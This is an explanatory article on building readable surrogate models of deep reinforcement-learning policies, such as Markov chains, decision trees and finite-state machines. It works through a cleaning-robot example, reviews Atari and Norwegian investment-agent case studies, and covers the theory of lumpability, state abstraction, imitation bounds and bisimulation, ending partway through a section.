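# Explaining deep reinforcement learning policies with Markov chains and other symbolic surrogate models

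## What a symbolic surrogate of a policy is

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that acts in some environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its policy is the rule it then uses to pick an action in each situation. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that takes in a situation as a list of numbers and outputs an action, and its intermediate calculations don't resemble reasons for that action. A symbolic surrogate is a second, much smaller model that people can read, fitted to the network's behaviour. It may be a set of situations with probabilities of moving between them, a decision tree, or a machine with a few memory states. The surrogate describes what the agent does while the network continues to control it.

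A second model is useful even though the network's weights are usually open to inspection, because someone can write out the exact calculation behind an action and still not know what the agent was responding to. A weight is a number by which the network multiplies one signal before adding it to many others. The same weight takes part in every decision, and a simple fact such as "battery is low" may be spread over hundreds of weights. In one well-studied family of game-playing networks, the last layer before the output describes a single moment of play with 512 unlabeled numbers.

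### How a fixed policy yields a Markov chain

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition rule P(s'|s,a), the probability of moving to state s' after taking action a in state s. At each step, the agent observes the state, acts, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The policy π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state.

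An MDP leaves open which action comes next, and a policy closes that gap. To find the chance of passing from s to s', take the actions one at a time, multiply the probability that the policy picks the action by the probability that the action leads to s', and add up the products:

P(s'|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a)

No action appears on the left-hand side, so the equation describes a Markov chain. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. Results about Markov chains therefore apply to the agent. For instance, if every state can eventually lead to every other and the chain does not cycle with a fixed period, the agent spends a definite long-run share of its time in each state. Belomestny and colleagues call these shares the state visitation distribution.

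This chain describes the agent and its environment together. A high probability of moving from one state to another may reflect the agent's choice, or an environment that tends to produce that transition whatever the agent does, and the sum combines the two. Surrogates of this kind therefore normally record the actions as well as the transitions.

Nobody can write out the full chain for an agent that works from camera images or continuous sensor readings. There are too many states, the agent meets most of them at most once, and the transition rule is usually unknown. Instead, one can group the states and count how often the agent moves from one group to another.

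### The counting recipe

Building a surrogate takes three steps. The first is to run the trained agent and record each situation, the action taken and the situation that followed. The second is to choose a discretiser, a function that assigns every raw situation to one of finitely many groups. It can use bins on a sensor reading, yes/no questions (predicates), or codes that a separate algorithm learns. Each group is an abstract state, and the surrogate treats all situations in it as one. The third step is to count the actions in each abstract state and the moves out of it, and divide each count by the number of recorded steps that began there.

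Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate transition probabilities this way. If an abstract state has n recorded transitions, each one adds 1/n to the probability of moving to its destination. They can use the transitions from the agent's training, so they don't need to collect more data. But an agent in training acts on policies that it later abandons, so they first discard every transition in which the finished policy would have acted differently. They also add a dummy state that marks the end of an episode and leads only to itself.

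An invented example shows the whole procedure. A cleaning robot's deterministic policy is a network that takes the battery level, the robot's position and a camera image as input every fifteen minutes. It chooses either "clean" or "charge", which means going to the dock and staying there. An observer records 200 steps and discretises the states by battery level alone, into High (above 60 percent), Middle (30 to 60 percent) and Low (under 30 percent). The counts are as follows.

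| Abstract state | Action | Next: High | Next: Middle | Next: Low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | clean | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Middle | clean | 0 | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Middle | charge | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Low | clean | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Low | charge | 0 | 20 | 16 | 36 |

For the transition matrix, ignore the actions and divide by the total for each abstract state (80, 80 and 40).

| From | To High | To Middle | To Low |
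|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Low | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the action table, ignore the destinations and divide by the same totals.

| Abstract state | Clean | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.00 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Low | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The formula for the chain holds for these numbers. In Middle, the robot cleans with probability 0.625 and charges with probability 0.375. It stays in Middle in 30 of 50 cases when it cleans and in 10 of 30 when it charges. The probability of staying is therefore 0.625 × 30/50 + 0.375 × 10/30 = 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.50, which is the entry in the centre of the matrix.

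The tables give a short explanation of the robot's behavior. It cleans whenever its battery is High, keeps cleaning in the Middle band, and goes to the dock only after the charge falls below 30 percent. In Low it charges nine times out of ten, and every recorded exit from Low came through charging. In the long run, the chain spends 40 percent of its time in High, 40 percent in Middle and 20 percent in Low. The owner may think 20 percent is too much time to spend with a nearly empty battery, and may also want to replay the four steps in which the robot kept cleaning with a low battery.

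The policy is deterministic, so the 0.625 to 0.375 split in the Middle row must come from the discretiser. The robot's battery passes through the Middle band on the way down, while the robot cleans, and again on the way up, while it sits on the dock. Binning by battery level merges the two passages, so the matrix gives a robot in Middle equal chances of moving to High or Low. In the recordings, however, no cleaning step led from Middle to High and no charging step led from Middle to Low. If the observer adds a predicate for whether the robot is on the dock, Middle separates into 50 steps in which the robot always cleans and 30 in which it always charges. The probabilities in a surrogate therefore depend on both the agent and the grouping. A grouped chain is itself a true Markov chain under a mathematical condition called lumpability. Topin and Veloso assume that the next abstract state depends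 only on the present one, and they accept some error in return.

### One decision or a whole policy

Many tools for explaining neural networks explain one output at a time. A saliency map, for example, marks the pixels of an image that most affect the network's output. It might highlight the battery gauge at the moment the robot turns for the dock. Topin and Veloso object that an agent's decisions come in sequences. A supervisor who knows which pixels mattered for one action still does not know what the agent is likely to do afterwards, or whether it is competent in general, and so has little basis for trusting it.

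An explanation of a single choice is usually called local, and an account of the whole policy is called global (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*). A surrogate is global, but it also provides local explanations. For example, the robot went to the dock at 22 percent because 22 percent is Low, it charges in 90 percent of Low steps, and charging is how it gets back to Middle. This explanation describes a regularity in the recordings. A surrogate built from behaviour alone cannot identify the computation inside the network that produced the action.

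A surrogate is a post-hoc model, meaning a readable model fitted after the network has been trained. The alternative is to train a policy that is readable from the start, such as a short list of rules, and let it control the agent. In his review of work up to 2024, Saulières counts 54 works that train readable policies and 34 that fit surrogates.

A readable policy is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from the behaviour. If the rules contain a mistake, the agent makes that mistake, and a reader can find it. A surrogate has the advantage of leaving the trained network unchanged. It can be fitted to an agent that already exists, including one whose task nobody has managed to solve with a short list of rules, but its description of the policy can be wrong. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, warn that post-hoc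 explanations of machine-learning models in general can mislead, be unstable, or be manipulated. They also stress that several models often predict about equally well while relying on different features. Similarly, two decision trees might imitate the same robot equally well, one using the battery level and the other using the time since the last charge. A good match with behaviour would not show which of the two the network uses. A surrogate should still meet this minimum requirement, called fidelity, which is how closely its behaviour matches that of the policy by some stated measure.

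### What each family represents

A Markov chain of abstract states represents sequences. It shows which states are likely to follow over one or more steps, the loops in which the agent may get stuck, and the share of time the agent spends in each state. Adding the agent's actions and their observed probabilities to the edges turns the chain into a policy graph. The chain doesn't show the boundaries of the abstract states, because the discretiser sets them before the transitions are counted.

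Decision trees represent conditions. Each internal node tests the present situation, and each leaf names an action. The robot's tree first tests whether the charge is under 30 percent. If so, the robot charges. If not, the tree tests whether the robot is on the dock with less than 60 percent. If so, the robot charges; otherwise it cleans. The fitting procedure chooses these tests, and so determines where the boundaries lie. The tree contains no transitions, so a reader can learn from it when the robot will charge, but not how often the robot runs low or for how long.

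Finite-state machines represent memory. In a Moore machine, as Saulières describes it, the output depends only on the current state, so each state has one action. The robot needs only two states. It cleans in "working" until a battery reading falls below 30 percent, then charges in "charging" until a reading rises above 60 percent. The machine needs no dock sensor because its state keeps the information lost when the battery levels were grouped into bins. Finite-state machines are therefore the natural surrogate for recurrent networks, which pass an internal memory from one step to the next, and for policies in tasks where a single observation does not reveal the full state of the environment.

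Decision trees are the most common choice. In Saulières's count of works on surrogates, 17 use decision trees and 9 use graphs, a group that includes Markov chains and machines. The rest fit programs, rule lists or equations.

### Origins

Researchers were extracting symbolic surrogates from trained models before deep reinforcement learning existed. In the 1990s they extracted if-then rules and decision trees from classifiers, and finite automata from recurrent networks. An agent adds a difficulty because its outputs help determine its next inputs. A rule that is right for each individual input may still give no information about where the agent will end up.

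An early application to deep agents came from the Technion in Haifa in 2016. The agents were deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate. Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, analysed such networks on three Atari games and found that the learned features sort game states into a hierarchy of groups. They identified the groups by eye. Baram, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models*, called that procedure tedious and automated it. Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor (2016), in *Visualizing Dynamics*, automated a related model and drew it as a directed graph. Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) combined this work in an expanded paper under the original title.

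Their discretiser groups states using the network's internal activations. For each game they recorded 120,000 states of play, each with the 512 activations of the last hidden layer. They reduced the 512 numbers to 50 by principal component analysis and then to two by t-SNE, a method that places similar points close together on a flat map. The network's estimate of future reward served as a third coordinate. A clustering algorithm then formed between 15 and 25 groups. Ordinary clustering ignores time, so they modified the algorithm to assign each point to the group whose centre is nearest to the whole run of moments around it in the same game.

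Baram and colleagues call the result a semi-aggregated Markov decision process. Groups replace single states, and "skills" replace single actions. Each skill carries the agent from one group to another over many steps. The probabilities come from counting, much as they did for the robot. The games are deterministic and the agents very nearly so, but the transitions between groups are probabilistic, which Baram and colleagues attribute partly to groups that contain more than one real situation. They do not claim that the grouped model is Markovian.

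A small maze in the expanded paper shows how much the representation matters. An agent walks to a ball and back. The two routes overlap, so grouping states by position alone mixes the way out with the way home, and the groups don't correspond to anything the agent is doing. When Zahavy and colleagues mirrored the coordinates of every state after the agent reached the ball, the routes no longer overlapped and the graph became readable. They claim that training a deep Q-network produces a similarly disentangled representation without anyone designing it.

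On the Atari games, the groups had recognisable content. In Breakout, where a ball knocks out a wall of bricks, the agent first digs a tunnel on the left side and then keeps the ball above the wall as long as it can. In Pacman, it visits the four bonus bricks in a set order. Seaquest is perhaps the most useful case because the agent plays it badly, scoring about 5,000 points against roughly 100,000 for human experts. The big rewards require the player to rescue six divers, but the agent never collected more than two and never explored the bottom of the screen. Having a diver available did not raise its estimate of future reward. The algorithm produced the groups, but the researchers had to interpret them, relying heavily on a map they coloured with features they had programmed by hand, such as oxygen level and number of divers.

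It is harder to judge how far the model can be trusted. The chosen grouping beat 10,000 random ones on all four criteria, but this is weak evidence because the clustering algorithm directly minimises one of them. The values computed from the model were close to the network's own estimates, but no test measured how often the model and the network would choose the same action. The most practical test used the model as an alarm. Zahavy and colleagues fitted one set of transitions to the best of 100 recorded games and another to the worst, then followed 60 new games and "ejected" the agent as soon as its moves looked more like those of the bad games. Games without an ejection scored on average 36 percent more than the full set of 60 in Breakout, 20 percent more in Seaquest and 4.7 percent more in Pacman. The model could therefore identify games that were going wrong, but nobody took over in the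 ejected games, so the percentages do not measure what a human operator would have gained by stepping in.

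## A case report: five investment agents rewritten as Markov models

Six years after the Atari graphs described game-playing agents, Maree and Omlin (2022), of the University of Agder in Norway, applied the same counting method to agents that invest savings. *Symbolic Explanation of Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Markov Models* replaces five neural networks with tables of probabilities and reports that the tables reproduce the networks' behaviour with high fidelity. The set-up is simple enough that readers can judge from the published details how much they can conclude from this result.

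The agents belong to a system for giving bank customers personal investment advice. Each represents one trait from a common model of personality: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or neuroticism. Every month an agent receives 10,000 Norwegian kroner and divides it among a savings account, property funds, stocks, luxury goods and extra mortgage payments. It never sells. Prices follow the S&P 500 stock index, a Norwegian property index and the Norwegian interest rate over the 336 months from January 1994 to December 2021. The agent's inputs are the portfolio's maturity, which rises steadily from 0 in the first month to 1 in the last, and two market indicators for each of the three series.

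### A penalty that gives each agent its habits

All five agents earn the same reward, the monthly change in the value of the portfolio. Trained on that alone, they would all learn the same policy. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Can Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Manage Prosperity Your Way?*, calculate that stocks were the best purchase in almost every month of their price history, so the common policy would be to buy nothing else. To get five different investors, they add a penalty that pulls each agent towards a preset mix of purchases. Training then maximises

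J(θ) = E[R(s,a)] − λL, where L = (1/M) Σⱼ (E[aⱼ] − π₀ⱼ)²

Here θ is the network's weights, and the first term is the expected reward. M is the number of assets, E[aⱼ] is the average share of the money the current policy puts into asset j, and π₀ⱼ is the share the designers want. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Maree and Omlin chose λ = 2. For example, the designers want the openness agent to put 84 percent into stocks and 16 percent into luxury goods. If it bought only stocks, L would be (0.16² + 0.16²)/5, or about 0.01. If it put everything into savings, L would be about 0.35.

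The preset mixes come from experts at a bank, who scored each asset on its returns, liquidity, capital requirements, risk and novelty, and also scored how much people with each personality trait value those properties. Combining the two sets of scores gives a number for each pairing of trait and asset. Negative numbers become zero, and the rest are scaled to add up to one.

| Agent | Savings | Property | Stocks | Luxury | Mortgage | Final portfolio (million kroner) |
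|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 | 18.8 |
| Extraversion | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| Agreeableness | 0.44 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 | 0.02 | 20.5 |
| Neuroticism | 0.64 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.24 | 16.4 |

The final values are after 334 months of investing, during which each agent paid in 3.34 million kroner. The agreeableness row adds to only 0.82. The experts' scores imply a mortgage share of 0.20 for that row, so the printed 0.02 is probably an error.

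Unlike most penalties of its kind, this one uses the same preset mix in every situation. Maree and Omlin first tried it on a small grid, in *Reinforcement Learning Your Way* (2022). They gave an agent a preset mix of 60 percent straight moves, 40 percent right turns and no left turns. When its destination lay to the left, the agent got there by a series of right turns. *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents* (2022), which Maree and Omlin wrote with others, proposes the same training for agents with virtues such as honesty.

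The training procedure in the grid paper appears to average an agent's actions over a batch of recorded steps before comparing them with the preset mix. A penalty on the average constrains what an investment agent buys overall but leaves it free to choose when. The conscientiousness agent used this freedom to buy property first and pay down the mortgage later, and the agreeableness and neuroticism agents used it to move into savings towards the end. The extraversion agent bought stocks every month.

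The late move into savings resembles the usual advice to take less risk with age, although neither the reward nor the penalty includes risk. Maree and Omlin (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Affinity for Personalized Prosperity Management*, left open whether the agents were only maximizing profit within the preset mix or had learned a deeper strategy. They planned to find out by extracting an explanation, which the Markov models provide.

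### Interpretation and explanation

Maree and Omlin distinguish between interpreting a model and explaining it. An interpretation is a person's reasoning about the model's behaviour, while an explanation is a symbolic representation of its predictions. The Markov model supplies the explanation, and the preset mix supplies the interpretation because it lets someone reason that the conscientiousness agent favours mortgage payments.

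Many researchers define an explanation partly by whether its audience can follow it. In his doctoral thesis, *Affinity-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Maree (2023) deliberately leaves the audience out of the definition, arguing that this makes explanations easier to compare. The drawback is that a table can count as an explanation even if nobody can follow it. This matters in practice here because each transition matrix covers 102 states and so has 10,404 entries. Maree and Omlin draw only the first 16 states, since a drawing of all 102 would be unreadable.

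### From market data to 168 states

The discretiser uses thresholds that traders already know. The relative strength index (RSI) compares the average size of recent price rises with that of recent falls, on a scale from 0 to 1. Traders treat a value below 0.3 as a sign that people have sold too much and a value above 0.7 as a sign that they have bought too much, which gives three bins. The moving average convergence divergence (MACD) is the difference between two running averages of the price over different periods. A positive value counts as a signal to buy and a negative one as a signal to sell, which gives two bins. Portfolio maturity has 28 bins, one for each year. The proportions that the agents invest go into five bins of equal width, so a month with 85 percent in stocks falls into the same bin as a month with 95 percent.

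The bins give 3 × 2 × 28 = 168 possible states, of which 102 occurred. Maree and Omlin find this unsurprising because the two indicators are related and some combinations are unlikely.

It is unclear which market's indicators the states include, so anyone rebuilding the surrogate would have to guess. The total of 168 combinations allows for only one RSI and one MACD, but the agents received both indicators for three series. The caption of the state diagram lists MACD and RSI indicators "of the property and stock indices, respectively". This may mean that MACD comes from the property index and RSI from the stock index, which would fit the total of 168. But the accompanying text compares the two markets' RSI curves with each other, and their MACD curves too, as if the states included all four indicators. That would give 6 × 6 × 28 = 1,008 possible combinations.

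### Why counting is enough

The paper introduces its surrogate as a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states that nobody can see and each state produces a visible signal with some probability. For example, a doctor sees a patient's symptoms but not the course of the infection. Estimating the probabilities is difficult because the sequence of states is also unknown. The standard method, the Baum-Welch algorithm, alternates between estimating the states and estimating the probabilities until the estimates settle.

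None of that is necessary here, because the states are bins of recorded market data and the date, so the state in every month is known. Maree confirms in the thesis that he and Omlin calculated the matrices directly. As with the cleaning robot, counting produces a transition matrix F and an action matrix E, which the paper calls the emission matrix.

The 336 months are spread over 102 states, an average of about 3.3 months per state. The probabilities on the published diagram's arrows are consistent with such small counts. They are all 0.25, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67, 0.75 or 1.00, the values that come from dividing by one, two, three or four. A probability of 0.67 may mean that something happened in two months out of three, in one particular year.

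### What the replay shows

Maree and Omlin test each Markov model by giving it only the initial state, letting it generate a sequence of states and actions, and plotting the actions beside those of the original agent. They conclude from the plots that the models predict the actions with high fidelity, with some uncertainty at the points where an agent changes its purchases. They give no numerical score for the match and hold back no data for testing. The plots also show the agents' actions after binning, so the comparison doesn't show any detail lost by sorting the actions into five bins.

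The published set-up supports several further inferences, which Maree and Omlin do not draw themselves. To begin with, the transition matrices contain no information about the agents. A monthly purchase of 10,000 kroner does not move the S&P 500, and no purchase moves the calendar. The probability of the next state is therefore the same whatever the agent does, and the formula for the chain reduces to

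Σₐ π(a|s) P(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s) Σₐ π(a|s) = P(s'|s)

All five agents faced the same market history, so counting must give them the same transition matrix, whatever their policies. The cleaning robot was different, because its battery level depended on whether it cleaned or charged. For the investment agents, the transition matrix summarises 28 years of markets, and only the action matrix describes what an agent does. Maree notes that in portfolio problems generally, buying and selling do not directly change prices, and suggests that this may be why such agents are hard to train without an added penalty.

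An agent's purchases change only its own holdings. The earlier description of the agents lists the current values of the assets among their inputs, but the Markov paper does not. If the agents did receive their holdings as input, the surrogate omits the only input that their purchases affected.

The replay can also drift in time, because a Markov chain does not track the date. Suppose a simplified chain has one state per year and leaves it with probability 1/12 each month. It stays in each state for twelve months on average, with a standard deviation of about eleven and a half months. Over 27 changes of year, the standard deviation grows to about 60 months, so a random replay could easily reach the last year five years early or late. Smaller states reduce the drift but do not remove it. If the chain passed once through 102 states in a fixed order, the standard deviation at the end would still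 be a little over two years. A replay that always made the most likely move would avoid random drift, but it would get stuck in the first state where staying was more likely than leaving. Maree and Omlin do not state which method they used or how many replays they ran. If the plots show single random replays, a close match over 28 years is partly luck.

### The table to beat

A much simpler surrogate is a table with one row for each of the 28 years, showing how the agent usually divided its money that year. The table needs no market indicators or transition matrix, and it cannot drift because the reader looks up the year. The extraversion agent bought stocks every month, so a single rule describes it, and any surrogate fitted to it would produce a perfect plot. The date on which the conscientiousness agent switched from property to the mortgage describes much of its behaviour.

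Maree and Omlin do not compare their models with such a table. They found, by varying the bins, that portfolio maturity is the most informative feature, which gives some reason to expect the table to do well. Without the comparison, we cannot rule out that the high fidelity comes entirely from the year included in every state.

The 102 states divide the years more finely, so a lookup table based on them will match the recorded months at least as well as the year table, even if the market indicators are irrelevant. With about three months per state, it can also fit chance patterns in the record. Held-out data would normally guard against this, but because of the discretiser, a surrogate built without 2008 would have no entries for that year. Holding back scattered months would be a weak test because neighbouring months are so similar. A better test would run the trained agents through a different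 price history, real or simulated, and check whether the old action matrix still predicted their purchases better than the year alone. The agents are neural networks that accept any input, so this test would be easy to run.

A second history would also distinguish an agent that had learned to invest cautiously in middle age from one that had memorised what to buy in each calendar year. Maree and Omlin read portfolio maturity as the investor's age and conclude that the agents' reduced dependence on market conditions increases confidence in how they would trade on unseen data. But in a single history, a maturity of one half always means the end of 2007, so the two agents would produce the same record and therefore the same surrogate.

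### Did the models answer the question?

The open question was why the agents reduce risk over time. Maree and Omlin conclude that the agents exploit compound growth by buying the assets with higher returns early and using the later years to fulfil their preset mix.

Arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose stocks grow by 8 percent a year and savings by 3 percent, and an investor must put one krone into each, investing the first krone with 27 years to go and the second with one year to go. Buying stocks first yields 7.99 + 1.03 = 9.02 kroner. Buying savings first yields 2.22 + 1.08 = 3.30 kroner. An investor who has to meet a fixed mix and wants the largest final sum will therefore buy the faster-growing asset first. This looks like growing caution, although the calculation doesn't include risk.

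However, this argument uses the training objective and the order of the purchases, both of which were available before anyone built a Markov model. The action matrix can show that savings came after stocks, but not why. The argument also fails for one of the agents. According to Maree and Omlin, the openness agent bought luxury goods first and then only stocks. In their simulation, luxury goods lose 20 percent of their value every year, so the opposite order would have left the agent far richer. They attribute the early luxury purchases to the taste for new experiences associated with openness, but the preset mix fixes only how much the agent should spend on luxury goods overall, which doesn't explain why it bought them first.

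### From the study to the bank

The full system advises each customer using a blend of the five agents. Other trained networks set the proportions based on the customer's spending history. The Markov models do not cover this step, so even a perfect surrogate of each agent would not show how the system chose a customer's blend. Maree and Omlin show blends for four real customers, whose simulated portfolios ended between 20.9 and 23.8 million kroner.

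By 2023, according to Maree's thesis, a major Norwegian bank had commissioned the advice system and was interested in turning it into a product. The thesis lists the Markov paper as a manuscript submitted to the journal *Expert Systems with Applications*.

The thesis does describe a readable surrogate for a model already in service, but that model is a classifier, not a policy. It sorts bank transactions into categories such as groceries and fuel. Maree and his co-workers grouped the transactions by their text and extracted keywords, such as "supermarket" for groceries. They fitted small decision trees for ambiguous keywords such as "Shell", where a payment may be for fuel or for something from the kiosk.

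## What can be proved about a discretised chain

The Markov models of the investment agents could drift by years because each abstract state covered several months, and the chain treated those months as interchangeable. In *Finite Markov Chains* (1960), the mathematicians John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the exact condition under which such a grouping introduces no error. Discretisation methods rarely meet this condition, so much of the later theory concerns how wrong a surrogate can be when the condition nearly holds, or when the surrogate chooses actions in place of the agent.

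### Lumpability

Sort the states of a Markov chain into groups. The chain is lumpable if, for any two groups G and H, every state in G has the same total probability of moving into H:

Σ P(s'|s₁) = Σ P(s'|s₂), summing over all s' in H, for any s₁ and s₂ in G

Two states in G may lead to different members of H, as long as their total probabilities of moving into H are equal. Under this condition, the next group can be predicted as well from the current group as from the exact state, and the sequence of groups is a Markov chain wherever the agent starts.

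A cycle of three states shows what happens without lumpability. The system always moves from a to b, from b to c, and from c back to a. If a and b are merged into one group, G, the chain is not lumpable, because b always moves to c and a never does. Counting transitions then gives a chain in which G leads to G half the time and to c half the time, and c always leads to G.

This merged chain has the correct long-run frequencies, with two thirds of the time in G and one third in c, and the correct average stay in G of two steps. But every real stay lasts exactly two steps, while a stay in the merged chain has a one-in-two chance of ending after one step and a one-in-eight chance of lasting more than three. Predictions further ahead are also wrong. A system now in c is certain to be back in c three steps later, but the probability under the merged chain is only one quarter.

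The correct averages follow from the counting itself. Let μ(s) be the long-run share of time in state s. Counting makes the probability of moving from G to H an average over the members of G, weighted by μ. Multiplying by the share of time in each group and adding up gives

Σ μ(G) P̄(H|G) = Σ μ(s) P(H|s) = μ(H)

where the first sum runs over groups and the second over single states. The true shares therefore balance in the merged chain too, however badly someone chose the groups. A surrogate that reproduces how often the agent visits each abstract state has passed no test, because a random grouping would do the same. Comparing the spread of stay lengths, or predictions several steps ahead, is more informative.

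The cleaning robot's chain fails the condition in its Middle state, because the robot went from there only to Low when cleaning and only to High when charging. The dock predicate removes this difference but leaves a smaller one, since a cleaning robot at 32 percent is about to drop into Low while one at 58 percent isn't. Binning any gradually changing quantity causes this problem, because the quantity is more likely to leave a bin when it is near the edge.

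For binned sensor readings, then, the useful question is how large the violation is. Total variation distance measures it. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that in every group, each member's probabilities of moving to the various groups lie within a distance δ of the surrogate's. Each step then adds at most δ of new error to the error already present, so a forecast k steps ahead is wrong by at most kδ. In the three-state cycle δ is 1/2, and the guarantee is empty after two steps. (Topin and Veloso measured how their own chains' predictions decline with distance.)

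Adding memory can repair a grouping. In the cycle, G is followed by G if the system has just come from c, and by c otherwise, so the previous and present groups together determine the next one.

### What a grouping can preserve

Lumpability concerns a chain in which the policy is already fixed. A grouping of an MDP's states may need to do more, such as serve several policies, or less, such as give only the next action. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman, 2006) orders the main kinds of grouping from finest to coarsest. In this scheme, the value of an action is the total future reward expected after taking it and then following a given policy.

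| Kind | What all states in a group share | What the grouping preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevance | Reward and probability of moving to each group, for every action | Dynamics |
| Q^π-irrelevance | Value of every action, under every policy | Values of all policies |
| Q*-irrelevance | Value of every action, under the best policy | Optimal values |
| a*-irrelevance | The best action and its value | The best choice and its worth |
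| π*-irrelevance | The best action | The best choice only |

A grouping that satisfies one row also satisfies the rows below it. Planning in the grouped model yields an optimal policy for the first four kinds of grouping, but may yield a worse one for the last, because the group mixes states in which the same action leads to very different rewards.

A trained network is rarely optimal, so for a surrogate the network's own policy replaces the best one. A decision tree whose leaves each contain a single action then meets the condition in the bottom row and need not meet any other. Sorting the robot's situations into two groups, those in which it cleans and those in which it charges, gives every action correctly. But the first group includes both a full battery and one at 32 percent, so the grouping is little use for forecasting when the robot will run low. A policy graph needs correct dynamics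 under one policy, which lumpability provides. The condition in the top row is stricter, because the states in a group must match even for actions the agent never takes.

### When the surrogate acts for itself

When a decision tree or a finite-state machine acts in place of the policy, its mistakes affect which states it reaches next. Suppose the surrogate disagrees with the policy in a share ε of recorded states, an episode lasts T steps, and each step costs at most 1. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the surrogate's expected total cost then exceeds the policy's by at most T²ε.

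The square comes from multiplying the probability of a mistake by the number of steps it can spoil. The surrogate has a small chance of making its first mistake at each of the T steps, and these chances add up to at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in situations that the recordings don't contain, where nothing limits its further errors, so one mistake can spoil all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T.

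A surrogate that goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers loses, on average, about half a step in a 10-step episode and 37 steps in a 100-step episode. The loss is about seventy times as large in an episode ten times as long, although action agreement on the recordings is 99 percent in both cases.

Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, changed the training data with a procedure called DAgger. It records the states the surrogate reaches when it acts, and labels each with the action the original policy would have taken. It then adds these examples to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats. DAgger suits neural networks well, because a network can supply an action for any state with very little computation. VIPER, a method for extracting decision trees, builds on DAgger.

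After enough rounds, the extra cost is at most about uTε. Here ε is the error rate on the states that the surrogates reach, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the original policy takes over immediately afterwards. If the policy can recover from any wrong action within five steps, u is at most 5, and an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps adds at most about 5. The quadratic bound for the same numbers is 100, which equals the length of the whole episode.

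The improvement depends on u. A cleaning robot whose battery dies far from its dock can't recover, so in such a task u may be as large as T, and the linear bound becomes quadratic again.

### Bisimulation

The imitation bounds limit how much a surrogate's mistakes can reduce performance, but they don't establish whether its transition probabilities are right. Checking those probabilities requires comparing the surrogate with the environment, and the standard tool for this is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and, for every action, give the same reward and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. Labels are yes/no facts that someone may want to check later, such as whether a pole is at a safe angle.

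This is the Kemeny-Snell condition applied to each action separately, with rewards and labels added, and it corresponds to the top row of the table. The definition refers to itself, but for a small MDP an algorithm can find the classes by repeated splitting. It first groups states that agree on rewards and labels, then splits any group whose members differ in their probability of reaching some other group, until no group needs splitting. If c in the three-state cycle has its own label, the algorithm starts with {a, b} and {c}, then separates a from b because only b leads to c.

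Exact bisimulation is too strict for measured data. Two states that reach a goal with probabilities 0.500 and 0.501 end up in different classes. Researchers therefore use distances that are zero for bisimilar states and grow as behaviour diverges. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compares two pairs of state and action by

d = |r(s,a) − r(s',a')| + γ W(P(·|s,a), P(·|s',a'))

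The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least total probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into another, with each amount multiplied by the distance it moves.

With such a distance, Rosas splits the error of values calculated in a grouped model into two parts:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

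The learning error measures how far the calculation is from a solution of the grouped model. The abstraction error measures how different the merged states are. Rosas proposes starting with coarse groups and refining them once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error, since further calculation with the same groups then gains little. The theorem concerns optimal values, and the tests use small problems whose states fit in a table. Surrogates built by counting have two similar sources of error. Longer recordings make the counts more precise but cannot separate situations that the discretiser has merged.

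Rosas also groups actions, whereas ordinary bisimulation compares them by name. In walking, "advance the free leg" commands the right leg when the left is planted, and the left leg when the right is planted. These two situations are mirror images, but ordinary bisimulation doesn't group them because the action names differ.

A discretiser can be trained directly for bisimulation. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) trains an encoder that turns the agent's history into a compact code. Its theory uses the information that the history adds to the present code about the next code and the reward. When this information is zero, histories with the same code are bisimilar. In the three-state cycle it is one bit for every step spent in G, because the merged group leaves two equally likely outcomes and the previous state determines which one occurs. The theorem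 that training reaches such a code assumes, among other things, that the data cover all histories and actions. Recordings of a single finished policy do not meet that assumption, since they contain only the actions that the policy takes.

### Learning the groups, the model and the policy together

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) starts from a trained policy and an environment whose rules are unknown. Its method simultaneously learns a discretiser, a small MDP and a new policy for that MDP, called the distilled policy. The distilled policy takes only the abstract state as input, but it can run in the real environment if the discretiser first converts each situation into an abstract state.

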